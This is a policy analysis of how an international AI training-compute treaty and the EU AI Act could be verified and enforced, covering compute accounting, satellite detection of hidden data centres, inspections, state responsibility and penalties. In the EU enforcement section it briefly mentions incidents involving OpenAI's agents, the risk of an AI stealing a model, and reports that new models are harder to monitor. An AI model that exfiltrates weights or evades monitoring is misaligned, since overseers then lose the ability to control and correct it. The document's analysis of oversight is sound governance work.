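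People disagree about how much these gaps matter. AI Frontiers' *An International AI Slowdown Is Ready Whenever Politicians Are* argues that inspectors who work alongside staff, question them and examine the hardware could already make it extremely hard to hide an unapproved run. This seems right when a government wants to catch the company, but much less convincing when the government ordered the training, because it can then choose the staff and threaten anyone who talks. Perrigo (2026), in *The People Building a Way to Slow Down the AI Race*, found that only a small group of engineers was working on the technical alternative in August. Shih, Song and colleagues (2026), in *US-China Verification of Frontier AI*, also conclude that some mechanisms are more mature than others and that they need more testing before the two countries could agree on an arrangement.

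If inspectors cannot verify what a data centre is computing, they can still check that it is switched off, which is cruder but much easier. In the summary *Recent work on AI workload verification & how it differs from Plan A*, David (in Somerville) (2026), a self-described non-expert, argues that a training pause agreed today would probably mean shutting data centres down, and that better verification tools would let them reopen. Governments would lose the ordinary uses of AI in the meantime, so the state of verification technology affects whether they sign at all.

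### Dean and Larsen's compute accounts

Lifland (2026) argues in *Verified Compute Allocation Disclosures as a Foundational Governance Tool* that nearly any limit on AI development fails if a company can do the forbidden work on compute that nobody monitors. Dean and Larsen (2026) propose published, audited compute accounts to address this. For each research job, the company would log its owner, code and data, which chips it used and when, and any further jobs or AI agents it started. For work that serves customers, the company would log the model and the amount of text, and keep the transcripts unless the customer's contract rules that out. Idle chips would get their own entry, since a company could otherwise report busy chips as idle.

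In one example, a company uses 64% of its compute for research that improves capabilities and 19% to serve customers, and leaves 7% idle. It would publish these figures along with descriptions of perhaps 30 randomly chosen projects that it had classed as unrelated to capabilities.

Dean and Larsen concede that a company determined to cheat could defeat this basic version, but they argue that extra auditing could still hold the error to about 6%. That figure is an estimate for a system nobody has built, and they say they are not very confident in any given detail of the plan. They want to cap capabilities research at 15% of a company's compute. If the error is 6% of total compute, a company that reports 15% could actually be using 21%, which would still be a large cut from 64%.

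The same 6% error is too large for policing a low cap on training. For a company with 100,000 H100s, it amounts to 6,000 chips, which could reach 10²⁴ FLOP in under five days but would need 13 years to reach 10²⁷. The accounts could therefore support a high cap or a limit on a company's total research compute, but enforcing a low cap requires checks on individual jobs. The accounts also depend on the company opening its database to auditors, which an uncooperative government can forbid.

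### How the IAEA gained wider powers after Iraq

In the 1980s inspectors from the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) regularly visited Tuwaitha, a nuclear research centre near Baghdad. Their job was to check the material Iraq had declared, and they found it in order. After the 1991 Gulf War, a new team, given far wider powers by the Security Council, discovered that Iraq had been running a secret programme to enrich uranium, partly in other buildings at Tuwaitha.

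The IAEA's board responded in 1997 with the *Additional Protocol*, a model agreement that widens inspection in three respects:

- States have to declare much more than nuclear material, including related research, uranium mines, every building on a nuclear site, and factories that make parts for centrifuges.
- Inspectors can ask to see these places at 24 hours' notice, or two hours for a building on a site they are already visiting.
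- They can take swabs, which reveal traces of uranium or plutonium long after the material has gone.

Under nuclear inspection rules, a state can protect secrets through *managed access*, for example by covering equipment that has nothing to do with the inspection. A compute treaty could adopt most of these rules. Governments would declare large electricity connections and cooling plants along with the chips, and inspectors could enter any building on a data centre campus. But inspectors would have no equivalent of the swabs used to find traces of nuclear material, since a chip that has trained a forbidden model looks like any other once somebody has wiped the storage.

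The Additional Protocol binds only states that conclude it. The Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty requires members without nuclear weapons to accept inspections, but it predates the Protocol by almost thirty years. More than 140 states have brought the Protocol into force. Brazil has not. It wants to protect its centrifuge technology and argues that the nuclear powers should disarm before others take on further duties. Egypt objects to accepting more inspections while Israel stays outside the treaty. Iran signed the Protocol in 2003 and applied it voluntarily until 2006, then again from 2016 to 2021.

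The IAEA can lose its best inspection tools in the countries where it most wants to use them. A compute treaty should therefore include wider inspection powers, such as surprise visits, from the start, even though this makes joining less attractive. A member government would then have to break a promise to refuse a surprise visit, rather than simply decline to sign an optional protocol.

### Searching for undeclared sites

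Satellites are the main tool for searching a country without its government's consent. Koopmanschap and Barten rely on a classifier that Joshua Clymer built in 2025 to recognise data centres in satellite images. It found every site in its sample that drew more than 10 megawatts, enough to run about 10,000 H100-equivalents, but missed all four smaller sites, which drew between 0.5 and 3.2 megawatts.

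Larger sites are easier to detect mostly because of their cooling equipment. A site with 10,000 H100-equivalents fits into a building of about 2,000 square metres but needs cooling towers or large chillers. That combination stands out because only about 3% of American commercial buildings below 18,500 square metres have a cooling tower. Smaller sites use equipment that is common elsewhere. The table also shows how long a site of each size would take to break the lowest and the highest of the proposed training bans.

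| Site (H100-equivalents) | What a satellite sees | Time to 10²⁴ FLOP | Time to 10²⁷ FLOP |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100,000 | A very large cooling plant | 7 hours | 289 days |
| 10,000 | Cooling towers on a fairly small building | 3 days | 8 years |
| 1,000 | Chillers like those of a hospital or supermarket | 29 days | 79 years |
| 100 | A shipping container with ordinary air conditioning | 289 days | 790 years |

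A cap of 10²⁷ FLOP is much easier to police than one of 10²⁴. Breaking the higher cap within a year takes either a site that satellites can find or dozens of smaller sites working together, while a single site that looks like a supermarket can break the lower cap in a month. This makes the stricter draft treaties harder to police, and the others will become harder to police as better algorithms force treaty bodies to lower their caps.

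Koopmanschap and Barten acknowledge that the evidence is thin, since the figure of 10,000 comes from one study of public images. Intelligence agencies may well do better, and smaller sites may be detectable with more effort. A classifier that catches every large data centre also needs a low false-alarm rate. If it wrongly flagged 1% of the 50,000 large buildings in some country, inspectors would have to check 500 buildings that are not data centres.

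The bigger limitation is that these results come from sites nobody tried to hide. Koopmanschap and Barten examined concealment only briefly and concluded that they couldn't rule out hidden facilities of 10,000 to 100,000 H100-equivalents. A government could build underground or put the chips in a factory that already has cooling towers.

Other detection methods also have limits. Electricity records can show a steady load of 10 megawatts, but aluminium smelters, paper mills and cryptocurrency mines produce the same pattern. A hidden site can also run its own generators, and an unwilling government won't release the records. Aircraft take sharper pictures than satellites but need permission to fly over. Intercepted communications reveal little because the heavy data traffic of a training run stays inside the building. Vibration sensors can help confirm an underground site once inspectors suspect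 a location.

*Could Underwater Data Centers Pose a Risk to AI Treaty Verification?* (Teague, Rajmohan and Muehlhaeuser, 2026) examines whether a state could hide 100,000 H100-equivalents on the seabed. A submarine cable could carry the 150 to 200 megawatts required, and seawater would cool the hardware. Repairs are the obstacle, because technicians can't reach into a sealed capsule even to reseat a loose cable. Meta's training run for Llama 3.1 405B, on 16,384 H100s, had an interruption every three hours on average. A rich state could install many spare parts and accept long delays. Heat from a working capsule would rarely show at the surface, so the best chance of discovery is during construction, when shipyards would have to build pressure hulls and some of the world's roughly 60 cable-laying ships would have to travel to the site. Teague and colleagues consider underground or disguised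 sites on land more likely.

### Why three weak methods can be worse than they look

The standard defence of imperfect methods is to combine them. Suppose that satellites miss a hidden site 50% of the time, sales records miss it 40% of the time and whistleblowers miss it 50% of the time. If the three are independent, the chance that all of them miss it is

0.5 × 0.4 × 0.5 = 0.1,

so investigators would find nine sites in ten. This is the arithmetic behind much of the optimism about layered verification, and it holds only if a failure of one method says nothing about the others.

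Concealment breaks the assumption that the methods fail independently, because a government that hides a site from satellites will also buy the chips through front companies and pick staff who won't talk. Suppose half of all hidden sites are careless and half are careful. The three methods miss 10%, 5% and 10% of careless sites, and 90%, 75% and 90% of careful ones, so their average miss rates are still 50%, 40% and 50%. But all three miss 0.9 × 0.75 × 0.9 = 61% of the careful sites and almost none of the careless ones, or about 30% of all hidden sites. That is three times the 10% they would all miss if their failures were independent.

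Investigators are more likely than not to find nothing at carefully hidden sites, which are presumably the ones that matter most. Repeating the same check doesn't help much, since a building that looks like a cold store one month will still look like one the next. Adding a method that fails for a different reason is more useful. For instance, a supplier's delivery records may still reveal a site that a thick roof hides from overhead, and a missing shipment of memory chips may reveal one even if its workers stay silent.

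### Ambiguous findings and challenge inspections

Most findings will be ambiguous, such as 12,000 missing chips or a warehouse with too many chillers. *There is no need for mutually trusted chips* recommends that both sides first test the monitoring system to learn its typical false alarms, then agree on a sequence of increasingly intrusive disclosures that must end in a finding of either technical error or malice. For the warehouse, a treaty might allow a week for a written explanation, another week for electricity bills and delivery records, and then a visit.

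A *challenge inspection* is one that a state demands because it suspects another state of a violation. Six of the eight proposals in Koopmanschap and Barten's comparison include challenge inspections. Under the Chemical Weapons Convention, a member can request one anywhere on another member's territory. The accused state has no right to refuse, and only a three-quarters vote of the treaty's Executive Council within 12 hours can stop the inspection. The rules allow up to five days between the first notice and entry to the site, where inspectors then work under managed access.

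A five-day wait for access would give the owner of a small cluster time to remove it. Sixteen H100s fill two servers, which two people could load into a van in an afternoon. Ten thousand fill 1,250 servers, and even if the owner moved them all, inspectors would still find the cooling plant and heavy power lines. The treaty could let inspectors seal the exits within hours of arriving and negotiate access afterwards, but the owner could still send a finished model's weights over the network before they arrived.

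By 2025 no state had requested a challenge inspection under the Chemical Weapons Convention. Requesting one means accusing another state of a violation, which is a serious diplomatic step. The accuser may have to reveal how it got its information, and it looks foolish if inspectors find nothing. New START, the 2010 American-Russian nuclear treaty, let each side inspect the other's declared bases up to 18 times a year without alleging a violation. A compute treaty could extend such a quota to suspected sites, so that a visit would not amount to an accusation.

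A government can still refuse to admit inspectors. In 1993 the IAEA asked to see two suspected waste sites in North Korea under its power to make special inspections, which predates the Additional Protocol. North Korea refused and announced that it would leave the Non-Proliferation Treaty. Baker and colleagues note that a treaty can class a refusal as a procedural violation, and that other states may also presume that the government is hiding a substantive one.

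A state that refuses an inspection is not necessarily hiding a violation. It may refuse because the building contains a codebreaking centre. Before the 2003 war, many governments took Iraq's record of evasion as evidence that it still had forbidden weapons, but it did not. The treaty can penalise the refusal itself, without anyone having to claim to know what is inside the building.

### Deciding whether a company or a state is responsible

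Proving that a forbidden training run took place doesn't establish who did it, because the chips may belong to a cloud company that never knew what its customer was training. Seferis and Fist conclude in *Detecting Compute Structuring in AI Governance is Likely Feasible* that cloud providers could probably detect customers who split up or alter their work to stay below a threshold. A provider that has tools for this and doesn't use them is harder to excuse.

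In international law, a state is responsible for its own ministries and armed forces, and for private companies that act on its instructions or under its control, but not automatically for everything its companies do. Scher and colleagues' draft avoids much of this difficulty by having states promise not to permit forbidden training. Investigators then have to show that the government knew, or should have known, about the training and did too little to stop it, rather than prove that a minister ordered it.

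The International Court of Justice drew this distinction after militants seized the American embassy in Tehran in November 1979. It held that the initial attack was not an act of the Iranian state, but that Iran had broken its duty to protect the embassy. The occupation became an act of the state once Ayatollah Khomeini endorsed it and decided to prolong it. A treaty body could apply the same test by notifying the government of a forbidden training run and giving it, say, 72 hours to stop the run and secure the weights. If the government complies, the violation is a crime by the company, not the state. If it blocks the inspectors or lets the training continue, the state becomes responsible for the violation and the treaty's penalties for states apply.

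A site's size is also evidence of whether the government knew about it. A government can plausibly say that it never noticed 16 chips in an office, but not a site that draws 150 megawatts, because somebody had to approve the power lines. Military guards, state financing or a purchase through a ministry's front company would also suggest that the government knew. If a foreign firm owns the site, the firm's home government may share the responsibility, provided the treaty covers companies' activities abroad.

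Investigators should publish separate findings on whether a forbidden run took place, who operated the chips, and what the government did after it was told, with a level of confidence for each. They can usually settle these questions more quickly than they can prove what the chips computed.

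## Enforcing the rules inside the European Union

The EU has given a central body more power to enforce AI rules than any other group of states has. The European Commission supervises general-purpose AI models itself and can fine their developers directly. National authorities enforce most of the AI Act's other duties, and the Commission can take a government to court if it neglects its part. The first route has moved fairly quickly since August 2026, while the second has barely started.

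### What the Commission can do to a company

*Enforcement of the AI Act*, a European Parliament briefing by Marcelin (2026), contrasts the AI Act's rules for AI models with the EU's data protection law, which national authorities enforce. Under the data protection law, the authority in the country where a company has its European headquarters normally leads the case. Ireland therefore handled most of the large complaints against Google and Meta, and critics accused it for years of being slow. The rules for AI models give a company's home government no such role. If the Commission investigates the French developer Mistral, France can complain but can't take over the case or close it. The Commission's AI Office must consult a board of member states before it evaluates a model, but the board only gives advice.

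The powers also cover any company that offers a general-purpose model in the EU, wherever its headquarters are (Stan, 2026, *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access*). 高 traces these powers to four articles of the Act.

| Step | What the Commission can do | Conditions and limits |
|---|---|---|
| Information request (Article 91) | Demand documents and answers by a deadline | Relies on the company's own records |
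| Evaluation (Article 92) | Test the model, demand access to it, including source code, and hire outside experts | Only if the documents are insufficient or to investigate a systemic risk |
| Corrective measures (Article 93) | Order the company to comply or reduce a risk, or restrict, withdraw or recall the model | Can order risk reduction only if an evaluation has raised serious concern |
| Fine (Article 101) | Charge up to 3% of yearly worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher | Must prove intent or negligence and hear the company first |

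The Commission can fine a company for refusing to answer, giving misleading answers or denying access to its model, even without finding that the model is dangerous. This power matters for compute rules because nobody can tell from a model's output how many FLOP went into training it. The Commission has to rely on the company's records, and the threat of a fine gives the company a reason not to falsify them. But these four articles don't let officials enter a data centre and count the chips.

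The €15 million figure applies to companies with a turnover below €500 million, since 3% of €500 million is €15 million. A company with a turnover of €20 billion risks a fine of up to €600 million. If one of its models earns €3 billion a year in Europe, losing the European market would cost it €600 million in about ten weeks. Withdrawal is therefore the stronger threat against a large company, although it would also hurt every European business that builds on the model. It has no effect on a model the company only uses internally, because that model is not on the market.

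The company can challenge a fine before the EU's courts, which may cancel, reduce or increase it. If the company loses and doesn't pay, the Commission can have the decision enforced in any member state where the company has assets. National authorities may check only that the decision is genuine, so a sympathetic government can't block collection.

A government outside the EU has other ways to protect its companies. In December 2025 the Commission fined the social network X €120 million under another EU law, the Digital Services Act. Later that month the United States barred Thierry Breton, the former commissioner who had championed the law, and four other Europeans from entering the country. The entry bans didn't cancel the fine, but officials will remember them when they decide the next case.

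### The first four months

The Commission sent its first formal requests for information on 24 August 2026, three weeks after its enforcement powers began. According to Mätzler, a lawyer whose firm represents model providers in the EU, the requests were titled "Simple request for information" but were more complex than the title suggests. Developers of models with systemic risk got additional questions about their extra duties.

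Henna Virkkunen described the questions in an interview for Euractiv's *L'UE demande aux développeurs d'IA de détailler leurs pratiques de sécurité*. The Commission asked how developers stop people, or an AI, from stealing a model, how much access they give outside evaluators, what they do with outside safety recommendations, and how they monitor a model's use after release. Separately, it asked more than 30 companies how they comply with copyright rules. Many developers had published only a sketchy summary of their training data, or none, though the duty to publish one had applied to new models for a year.

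Asked on 11 September about the incidents with OpenAI's agents, Commission spokesman Thomas Regnier said it was "high time for these providers to get their house in order" and that the Commission could recall models in extreme cases. The Commission had not publicly raised a recall over specific incidents before, according to *EU droht KI-Anbietern mit Modell-Rückruf* (Cornelißen, 2026).

In October, the Commission sent OpenAI and Anthropic requests about the incidents themselves. dpa-AFX's *KI-Angriffe* (2026) reported the requests around 9 October, 12 weeks after Hugging Face disclosed the break-in. According to Uuk's summary, the Commission asked how many incidents there had been, where they had affected the EU, and what the companies had since changed in their risk assessment and security. It also asked about reports that the newest models are becoming technically harder to monitor.

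On 4 December Bloomberg reported that the Commission was preparing formal investigations of OpenAI and Anthropic, which could open in December or January. *EU 'currently assessing' OpenAI and Anthropic replies as probes loom* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that the Commission would confirm only that it had sent requests for information and was assessing the replies. Bloomberg's sources think the incidents could count as a failure to assess risk during internal research, which would avoid the dispute over pre-release testing. Lawyers have questioned whether the Act extends that far.

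So far the Commission has used only the first of its four powers. A fine is probably a long way off. The case against X took two years from the opening of formal proceedings to the fine, and at that pace a decision on the summer's breaches would come around the end of 2028. By then the models involved will have been obsolete for some time. An order under Article 93 could come much sooner, because the Commission doesn't have to impose a fine first.

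Staffing is a constraint. The unit that evaluates the models had 36 people when the powers took effect, according to *EU AI Act enforcement starts Sunday with a 36-person team* (Stan, 2026). They have to read the replies, test models and prepare decisions that will survive in court against companies that can each hire more lawyers than the unit has staff. The Commission has sought outside help. It appointed a lead scientific adviser for testing and, as Mätzler and 高 describe, opened separate reporting channels for complaints from the public, companies that build on somebody else's model, and whistleblowers, who can report confidentially. The whistleblower channel may be the most useful of the three for compute, since an engineer who worked on a training run knows roughly how large it was.

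### States that missed the deadline for naming authorities

The rules for AI systems, as opposed to models, depend on national authorities in each of the 27 member states. Each state had to name at least two by 2 August 2025. A *market surveillance authority* checks systems already on sale and can demand documents, order corrections and impose fines. A *notifying authority* approves the organisations that certify high-risk systems. One market surveillance authority in each state must also serve as the *single point of contact* for the Commission and the other states.

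A month after the deadline, the Commission's list had contacts for seven of the 27 states, according to ECO News' *Portugal is not alone* (2025). Six months later, in March 2026, it had eight, as Marcelin notes. That count slightly overstates progress, because an April copy of the European Commission's *Market Surveillance Authorities under the AI Act* marks three of the eight, Luxembourg, Slovenia and Spain, as awaiting final adoption.

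In other respects the list is too pessimistic. Denmark, Finland and Hungary were all blank in April, although each had already appointed its authorities by law or decree. The Future of Life Institute, an American non-profit that campaigns on AI risk, looks at national legislation instead, and its overview of 17 June 2026 is the most recent full count:

| Status in June 2026 | Number of states | Which ones |
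|---|---|---|
| Both kinds of authority named | 9 | Cyprus, Denmark, Finland, Hungary, Ireland, Italy, Lithuania, Malta, Slovenia |
| Draft law, announcement or only one authority named | 12 | Czech Republic, France, Germany, Latvia, Luxembourg, Netherlands, Poland, Portugal, Romania, Slovakia, Spain, Sweden |
| No authority named | 6 | Austria, Belgium, Bulgaria, Croatia, Estonia, Greece |

Some states have made progress since then. Germany's cabinet approved its bill only in February 2026, but its network regulator now has a working point of contact, as the Bundesnetzagentur's *Single Point of Contact* shows.

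The delay looks more like incapacity than defiance. Officials interviewed for *EU countries see no easy fix to AI governance coordination challenge* (Bertuzzi, 2026) mention limited capacity and national structures that don't fit together. The Dutch draft law involves ten authorities, and Ireland has assigned enforcement to 15 existing bodies. Even Spain, which created a specialised AI agency in 2023, before the Act was adopted, still lacked a law to complete the arrangement in June 2026.

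The AI Act's first bans have applied since February 2025. Since August 2026, chatbots have also had to identify themselves and deepfakes have needed labels, with fines of up to €15 million or 3% of turnover, according to Help Net Security's *EU begins enforcing AI Act, putting AI models under the microscope* (2026). In a state with no authority, these duties apply, but no regulator can impose the fines. A letter from civil society groups, epicenter.works' *Keep AI Act National Implementation On Track*, makes this complaint.

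States' delays in naming enforcement offices don't affect the duties attached to the Act's compute threshold, because the Commission enforces them. Such delays would affect a compute treaty that relied on national inspectors. If rich states with large civil services can't name an office within a year of the deadline, a treaty's drafters should expect worse from states that never wanted inspectors.

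### From formal notice to a second judgment

When a member state breaks EU law, the Commission can open *infringement proceedings*. It first sends a letter of formal notice, which usually gives the government two months to reply. If the reply doesn't satisfy it, the Commission sends a *reasoned opinion*, a formal statement of the breach with another deadline. It can then refer the case to the EU's Court of Justice. The first judgment normally only declares that the state has broken the law. If the state ignores the judgment, the Commission sends another letter and goes back to the Court, which can then impose a lump sum, a daily penalty or both.

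The case over Hungary's treatment of asylum seekers went through every stage:

| Stage | Date |
|---|---|
| Letter of formal notice | December 2015 |
| Reasoned opinion | December 2017 |
| Commission decides to refer the case to the Court | July 2018 |
| First judgment, no fine | December 2020 |
| Second letter of formal notice | June 2021 |
| Commission decides to return to the Court | November 2021 |
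| Second judgment, with a fine | June 2024 |

The process took eight and a half years, less than five of them before the Court. The Commission took two years to get from the first letter to the reasoned opinion.

A faster route exists only for directives, which set goals that each state has to write into its own law. If a state fails to report that it has done so, the Commission can ask for a fine the first time it goes to court. In March 2025 the Court fined five states this way for being late with a whistleblower directive, a little over three years after the deadline. The Commission uses the procedure against many states at once. On 25 September 2026 it sent letters to 18 states over a single set of electricity market rules, according to The Brussels Times' *EU targets majority of member states for missed deadlines on key reforms* (2026).

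The AI Act is a *regulation*, so it doesn't need to be rewritten into national law. The treaty article on the faster route mentions only measures that transpose a directive, presumably because its drafters thought a regulation left nothing for national parliaments to do. But most states still need a law to appoint an authority and give it the power to fine. Choosing a regulation made the rules stronger against companies, but it also means that a state that names no authority can be fined only after two trials.

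The Commission "may launch a formal infringement procedure" against states that missed the deadline, according to its page on the authorities. It doesn't appear to have launched one under the AI Act by early December 2026. The closest parallel is the Deforestation Regulation, which is meant to keep goods grown on cleared forest land out of the EU and required states to name authorities by 30 December 2023. In November 2026 the Commission sent formal notices to Bulgaria, Greece, Malta and Poland for failing to do so fully, according to EUbusiness' *November 2026 EU infringements package* (2026).

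The Commission waited almost three years before sending letters about missing authorities under the Deforestation Regulation. After the same wait, the first letters under the AI Act would go out in mid-2028. They may come earlier, because the EU had twice postponed the Deforestation Regulation's main duties by the end of 2025, which made the missing authorities less urgent. But the Omnibus has similarly postponed duties for high-risk AI. Nobody can force the Commission to sue a member state, because the Court ruled decades ago that the Commission is free to decide whether to do so. Another member state can sue instead, but governments rarely sue each other.

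### Working out a penalty

The Commission published its present formula for daily penalties in January 2023:

daily penalty = €3,000 × seriousness × duration × *n*

Seriousness runs from 1 to 20. Duration adds 0.1 for each month between the first judgment and the decision to go back to court, with a minimum of 1 and a maximum of 3. The factor *n* adjusts for the size of the country:

*n* = (GDP ÷ average GDP)^(2/3) × (population ÷ average population)^(1/3)

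The averages cover all 27 member states, so a state of average size has an *n* of 1. In 2023 Germany's *n* was 6.16 and Estonia's was 0.06. The Commission also asks for a lump sum for the time between the two judgments, using a flat rate of €1,000 a day and no duration factor.

Suppose the Court finds that both countries have failed to set up an AI authority, and both ignore the judgment. The Commission returns to court after 13 months, which makes the duration factor 1.3. The second judgment comes 900 days after the first. The seriousness factor is 10, the value the Commission used for the late whistleblower laws.

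| | Germany | Estonia |
|---|---|---|
| Daily penalty (€3,000 × 10 × 1.3 × *n*) | €240,240 | €2,340 |
| Daily penalty over a year | €87.7 million | €854,000 |
| Lump sum (€1,000 × 10 × *n* × 900 days) | €55.4 million | €540,000 |

Today's amounts would differ somewhat because the Commission updates the rates and country factors, but these figures are realistic. In the whistleblower case, the Court ordered Estonia to pay €500,000 plus €1,500 a day until it complied.

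A year of penalties costs about one euro per German and 60 cents per Estonian. That is still enough for this kind of breach, because giving the job to an existing agency costs a government less, so it has no reason to hold out once the penalty starts. But the penalty starts so late that a minister who delays today will probably have left office by then.

The same formula would be much too weak to deter a government protecting its AI industry. The 20,000 H100s in the earlier example of an exempt data centre cost about $625 million in 2025, enough to pay Germany's daily penalty for roughly six years. Even if seriousness and duration were both scored at the maximum, Germany would owe about €1.1 million a day, or €405 million a year. A government that believed a frontier model was vital to its economy or army might well think that worth paying.

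### Hungary's fine and how the Commission collected it

The Court isn't bound by the Commission's formula. In the Hungarian asylum case, the Commission had asked for a lump sum of at least about €1 million and about €16,000 a day. On 13 June 2024 the Court ordered Hungary to pay €200 million, plus €1 million a day until it complied. The daily penalty was about 60 times what the Commission had requested. The Court found that Hungary was deliberately evading a common EU policy, and called the breach unprecedented and exceptionally serious. A state that openly defied a compute rule could expect to be treated more like Hungary than Estonia.

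Hungary refused to pay. The EU can't forcibly collect the money from a government, because the treaty provision that makes its decisions enforceable covers only "persons other than States". But the Commission also pays out the EU's farm subsidies and regional aid, and EU budget law lets it deduct a state's debts from upcoming payments. After Hungary missed the final deadline in September 2024, the Commission began deducting the €200 million from its payments to the country. It can recover the daily penalties in the same way.

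The Commission had already collected a penalty from Poland by deduction. In February 2021 the Czech Republic sued Poland over the Turów coal mine near their border. That May the Court of Justice ordered Poland to stop mining while the case was pending. Poland kept mining, so in September the Court imposed a penalty of €500,000 a day. When Poland didn't pay, the Commission deducted about €68.5 million from its EU funds, and in May 2024 the EU's General Court upheld the deductions.

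The Turów case also shows that the Court can impose a penalty within seven months. The Court can make such an interim order for breaches of a regulation too, but the applicant has to show that waiting for the judgment would cause serious and irreparable harm. A state's failure to set up an authority would hardly cause such harm, but a government might cause it by letting a company continue a dangerous training run that a future EU law prohibited.

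Collecting fines does not necessarily change a state's conduct. Poland never stopped operating the mine, and the two governments settled the dispute in February 2022. By the end of 2025, Hungary had still not brought its asylum rules into line with EU law, and its daily penalties had exceeded €560 million on top of the lump sum. Its government had built much of its political identity on opposing immigration, and the fine let it tell voters that Brussels was punishing them for that opposition.

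Deductions also work only if the state receives EU money, but even Germany, which pays more into the EU budget than it gets back, receives several billion euros a year in farm subsidies and other funds. The EU can also suspend much larger sums when a breach of the rule of law threatens its budget, as it did in December 2022 when it froze €6.3 billion for Hungary. But that procedure exists to protect the EU's money, so failing to appoint an AI regulator wouldn't trigger it.

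### Whether to cooperate first

Critics think the Commission is too patient. The open letter that asked EU leaders to back a Technology Stability Board, whose supporters include the researcher Stuart Russell, also calls for full enforcement of the model rules, according to Uuk. The signatories want the Commission to follow its requests for information with the rest of the available steps, from evaluations to fines and removal from the market. They also point out that the strictest duties depend on what companies say about themselves, and ask the EU to build the capacity to check those claims, including claims about compute. This second demand seems more important, because a regulator that can't check a training compute figure will accept a false one however severe its penalties are.

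The Commission has taken a different view in practice. Virkkunen told Euractiv that some developers got no request in August because the Commission had been in very close dialogue with them for months. Mätzler, who saw the first year from the companies' side, calls supervision in that year "very cooperative". The AI Act encourages this by letting the AI Office hold a structured dialogue with a company before demanding information, access or changes. If the company offers to reduce a systemic risk, the Commission can make the offer binding and close the matter.

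There are good reasons to work this way. A small unit learns faster from engineers who are willing to explain their systems than from lawyers answering numbered questions. Courts can also overturn decisions made without enough evidence. The Commission fined the chipmaker Intel €1.06 billion in 2009 for abusing its market position, but lost its final appeal over that fine in 2024. Most disputes with member states also end without a judgment. In November 2026 alone, the Commission closed 55 infringement cases because the governments had fixed the problem, according to EUbusiness.

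But cooperation has had a fair chance in two areas, and in neither did it produce what the Commission needed. After a year of informal contact, many developers had still not published a proper summary of their training data. Bot Mutiny reported that the documents OpenAI and Anthropic volunteered after the summer's break-ins did not satisfy the AI Office. Jonas Tallberg's research on EU compliance, discussed earlier, found that help and coercion work best together, but so far enforcement of the AI Act has involved a lot of help and little coercion. Opening formal investigations would be a reasonable next step, even if they end in binding commitments instead of fines.

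The right approach to each member state depends on how far it has got. A formal notice would achieve little in the 12 states that already had a draft law or a partial arrangement in June, because it can't make a parliament vote faster. It makes more sense for any of the other six that still have neither. Sending one takes the Commission almost no effort, and the 18 letters it sent about electricity rules suggest that it is willing to annoy many governments at once.

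Centralisation is another way to deal with late states, and the Omnibus, which became law in July 2026, was partly meant to achieve it. The Commission's original proposal, as Marcelin describes it, put the AI Office in charge of AI systems built on a model from the same company, as well as those inside the largest online platforms and search engines. The Commission has also drafted procedural rules for the AI Office's cases against AI systems, on which there are comments in the Future of Life Institute's *Feedback on the Draft Implementing Regulation on AI Office Enforcement Proceedings*. A new compute rule could go further and include a default:

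> If a member state has not notified the Commission of a working authority by the deadline, the Commission exercises that authority's powers in the state's territory until the state does so.

A government that values its independence would then have a reason to name an office quickly, and companies would face a regulator from the first day. States would probably object that the Commission was taking over their administration, although they could prevent this by naming the office on time. Staffing would be a harder problem, because in June 2026 such a clause would have made the Commission responsible for supervision in at least six countries, and it would need far more people to do that.

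## Penalising a state under a treaty

A treaty body can penalise a state only by asking the other members to withhold something the accused state values, such as money, trade or a vote in their meetings. The penalty therefore works only if those members are willing to carry it out. The body can't do what the European Commission did to Hungary, because it has no farm subsidies from which to deduct a fine, and usually no court that its members have to obey.

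### The deterrence condition

A government that weighs the costs and benefits of a violation will be deterred if

chance of detection × chance that members act × size of the penalty > gain from the violation.

The second factor is the chance that members act once they have detected the violation. Suppose the gain is 10, members detect 60% of violations and they act on half of those. They then penalise 30% of violations (0.6 × 0.5), so to deter a violation the penalty must exceed 10 ÷ 0.3, or about 33, which is more than three times the gain.

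| Situation | Chance of detection | Chance of action | Penalty must exceed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Starting case | 60% | 50% | 33 |
| Better inspections | 90% | 50% | 22 |
| Penalty applies almost automatically | 60% | 90% | 19 |
| Both improvements | 90% | 90% | 12 |
| Violator is too powerful for most members to confront | 60% | 10% | 167 |

Raising the chance of action against a violating state from 50% to 90% increases the expected penalty as much as nearly doubling the penalty itself, though treaty drafters tend to argue about the penalty's size.

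A state can also leave the treaty if it would lose less by leaving than by accepting the penalty. If leaving means a loss of 12, a nominal penalty of 40 is effectively only 12. With a 0.3 chance of being penalised, the expected loss is 0.3 × 12 = 3.6, which won't deter a state from a violation that gains it 10.

### Who decides, and who can block

The table lists the usual steps from mild to severe, each with an existing body that can take it.

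| Step | Example | Who decides | Can the accused block it? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Request for clarification | Chemical Weapons Convention | Any member | No, but its answer may be worthless |
| Special inspection | IAEA | The agency asks, and its 35-member board can declare access urgent by majority vote | Not legally, but it controls the gates |
| Formal finding | Montreal Protocol | A committee of ten states recommends; all parties decide, by two thirds if consensus fails | No |
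| Public listing | Financial Action Task Force | Its members, by consensus | Only with allies among the members |
| Loss of votes | Chemical Weapons Convention | All members, by two thirds of those voting | No |
| Loss of benefits | Kyoto Protocol | Ten experts, by three quarters, with majorities from both industrial and developing countries | No, but it can leave |
| Collective countermeasures | General international law | Each government for itself | No |
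| Referral to the UN Security Council | IAEA | The board refers by majority; the Council needs nine of 15 votes and no veto | Only if it or an ally has a veto |

The UN Charter requires a party to a dispute to abstain from voting in the Security Council only when the Council is recommending a peaceful settlement. A permanent member can therefore veto sanctions against itself.

### Russia's late phase-out and the grey list

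In 1995 Russia told the other parties to the Montreal Protocol that it would miss the January 1996 deadline for ending CFC production. Under the treaty's non-compliance procedure, a committee adopts recommendations without the state under examination taking part. The full meeting of the parties can then offer help, issue a caution, or suspend rights such as trade and funding. It offered Russia international money on the condition that Russia report its progress, but allowed it to export the chemicals only to other former Soviet republics. Russia objected to the export limits, and the other parties adopted them anyway. Foreign donors helped pay to close the factories, and Russia stopped making CFCs in December 2000, five years late.

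Russia had admitted its breach, so the other parties did not have to detect it, and they controlled money that Russia badly needed. A compute treaty could treat a poor member that had fallen behind on its obligations in the same way. This would not work on the United States or China, because neither needs anyone else's money to close a data centre.

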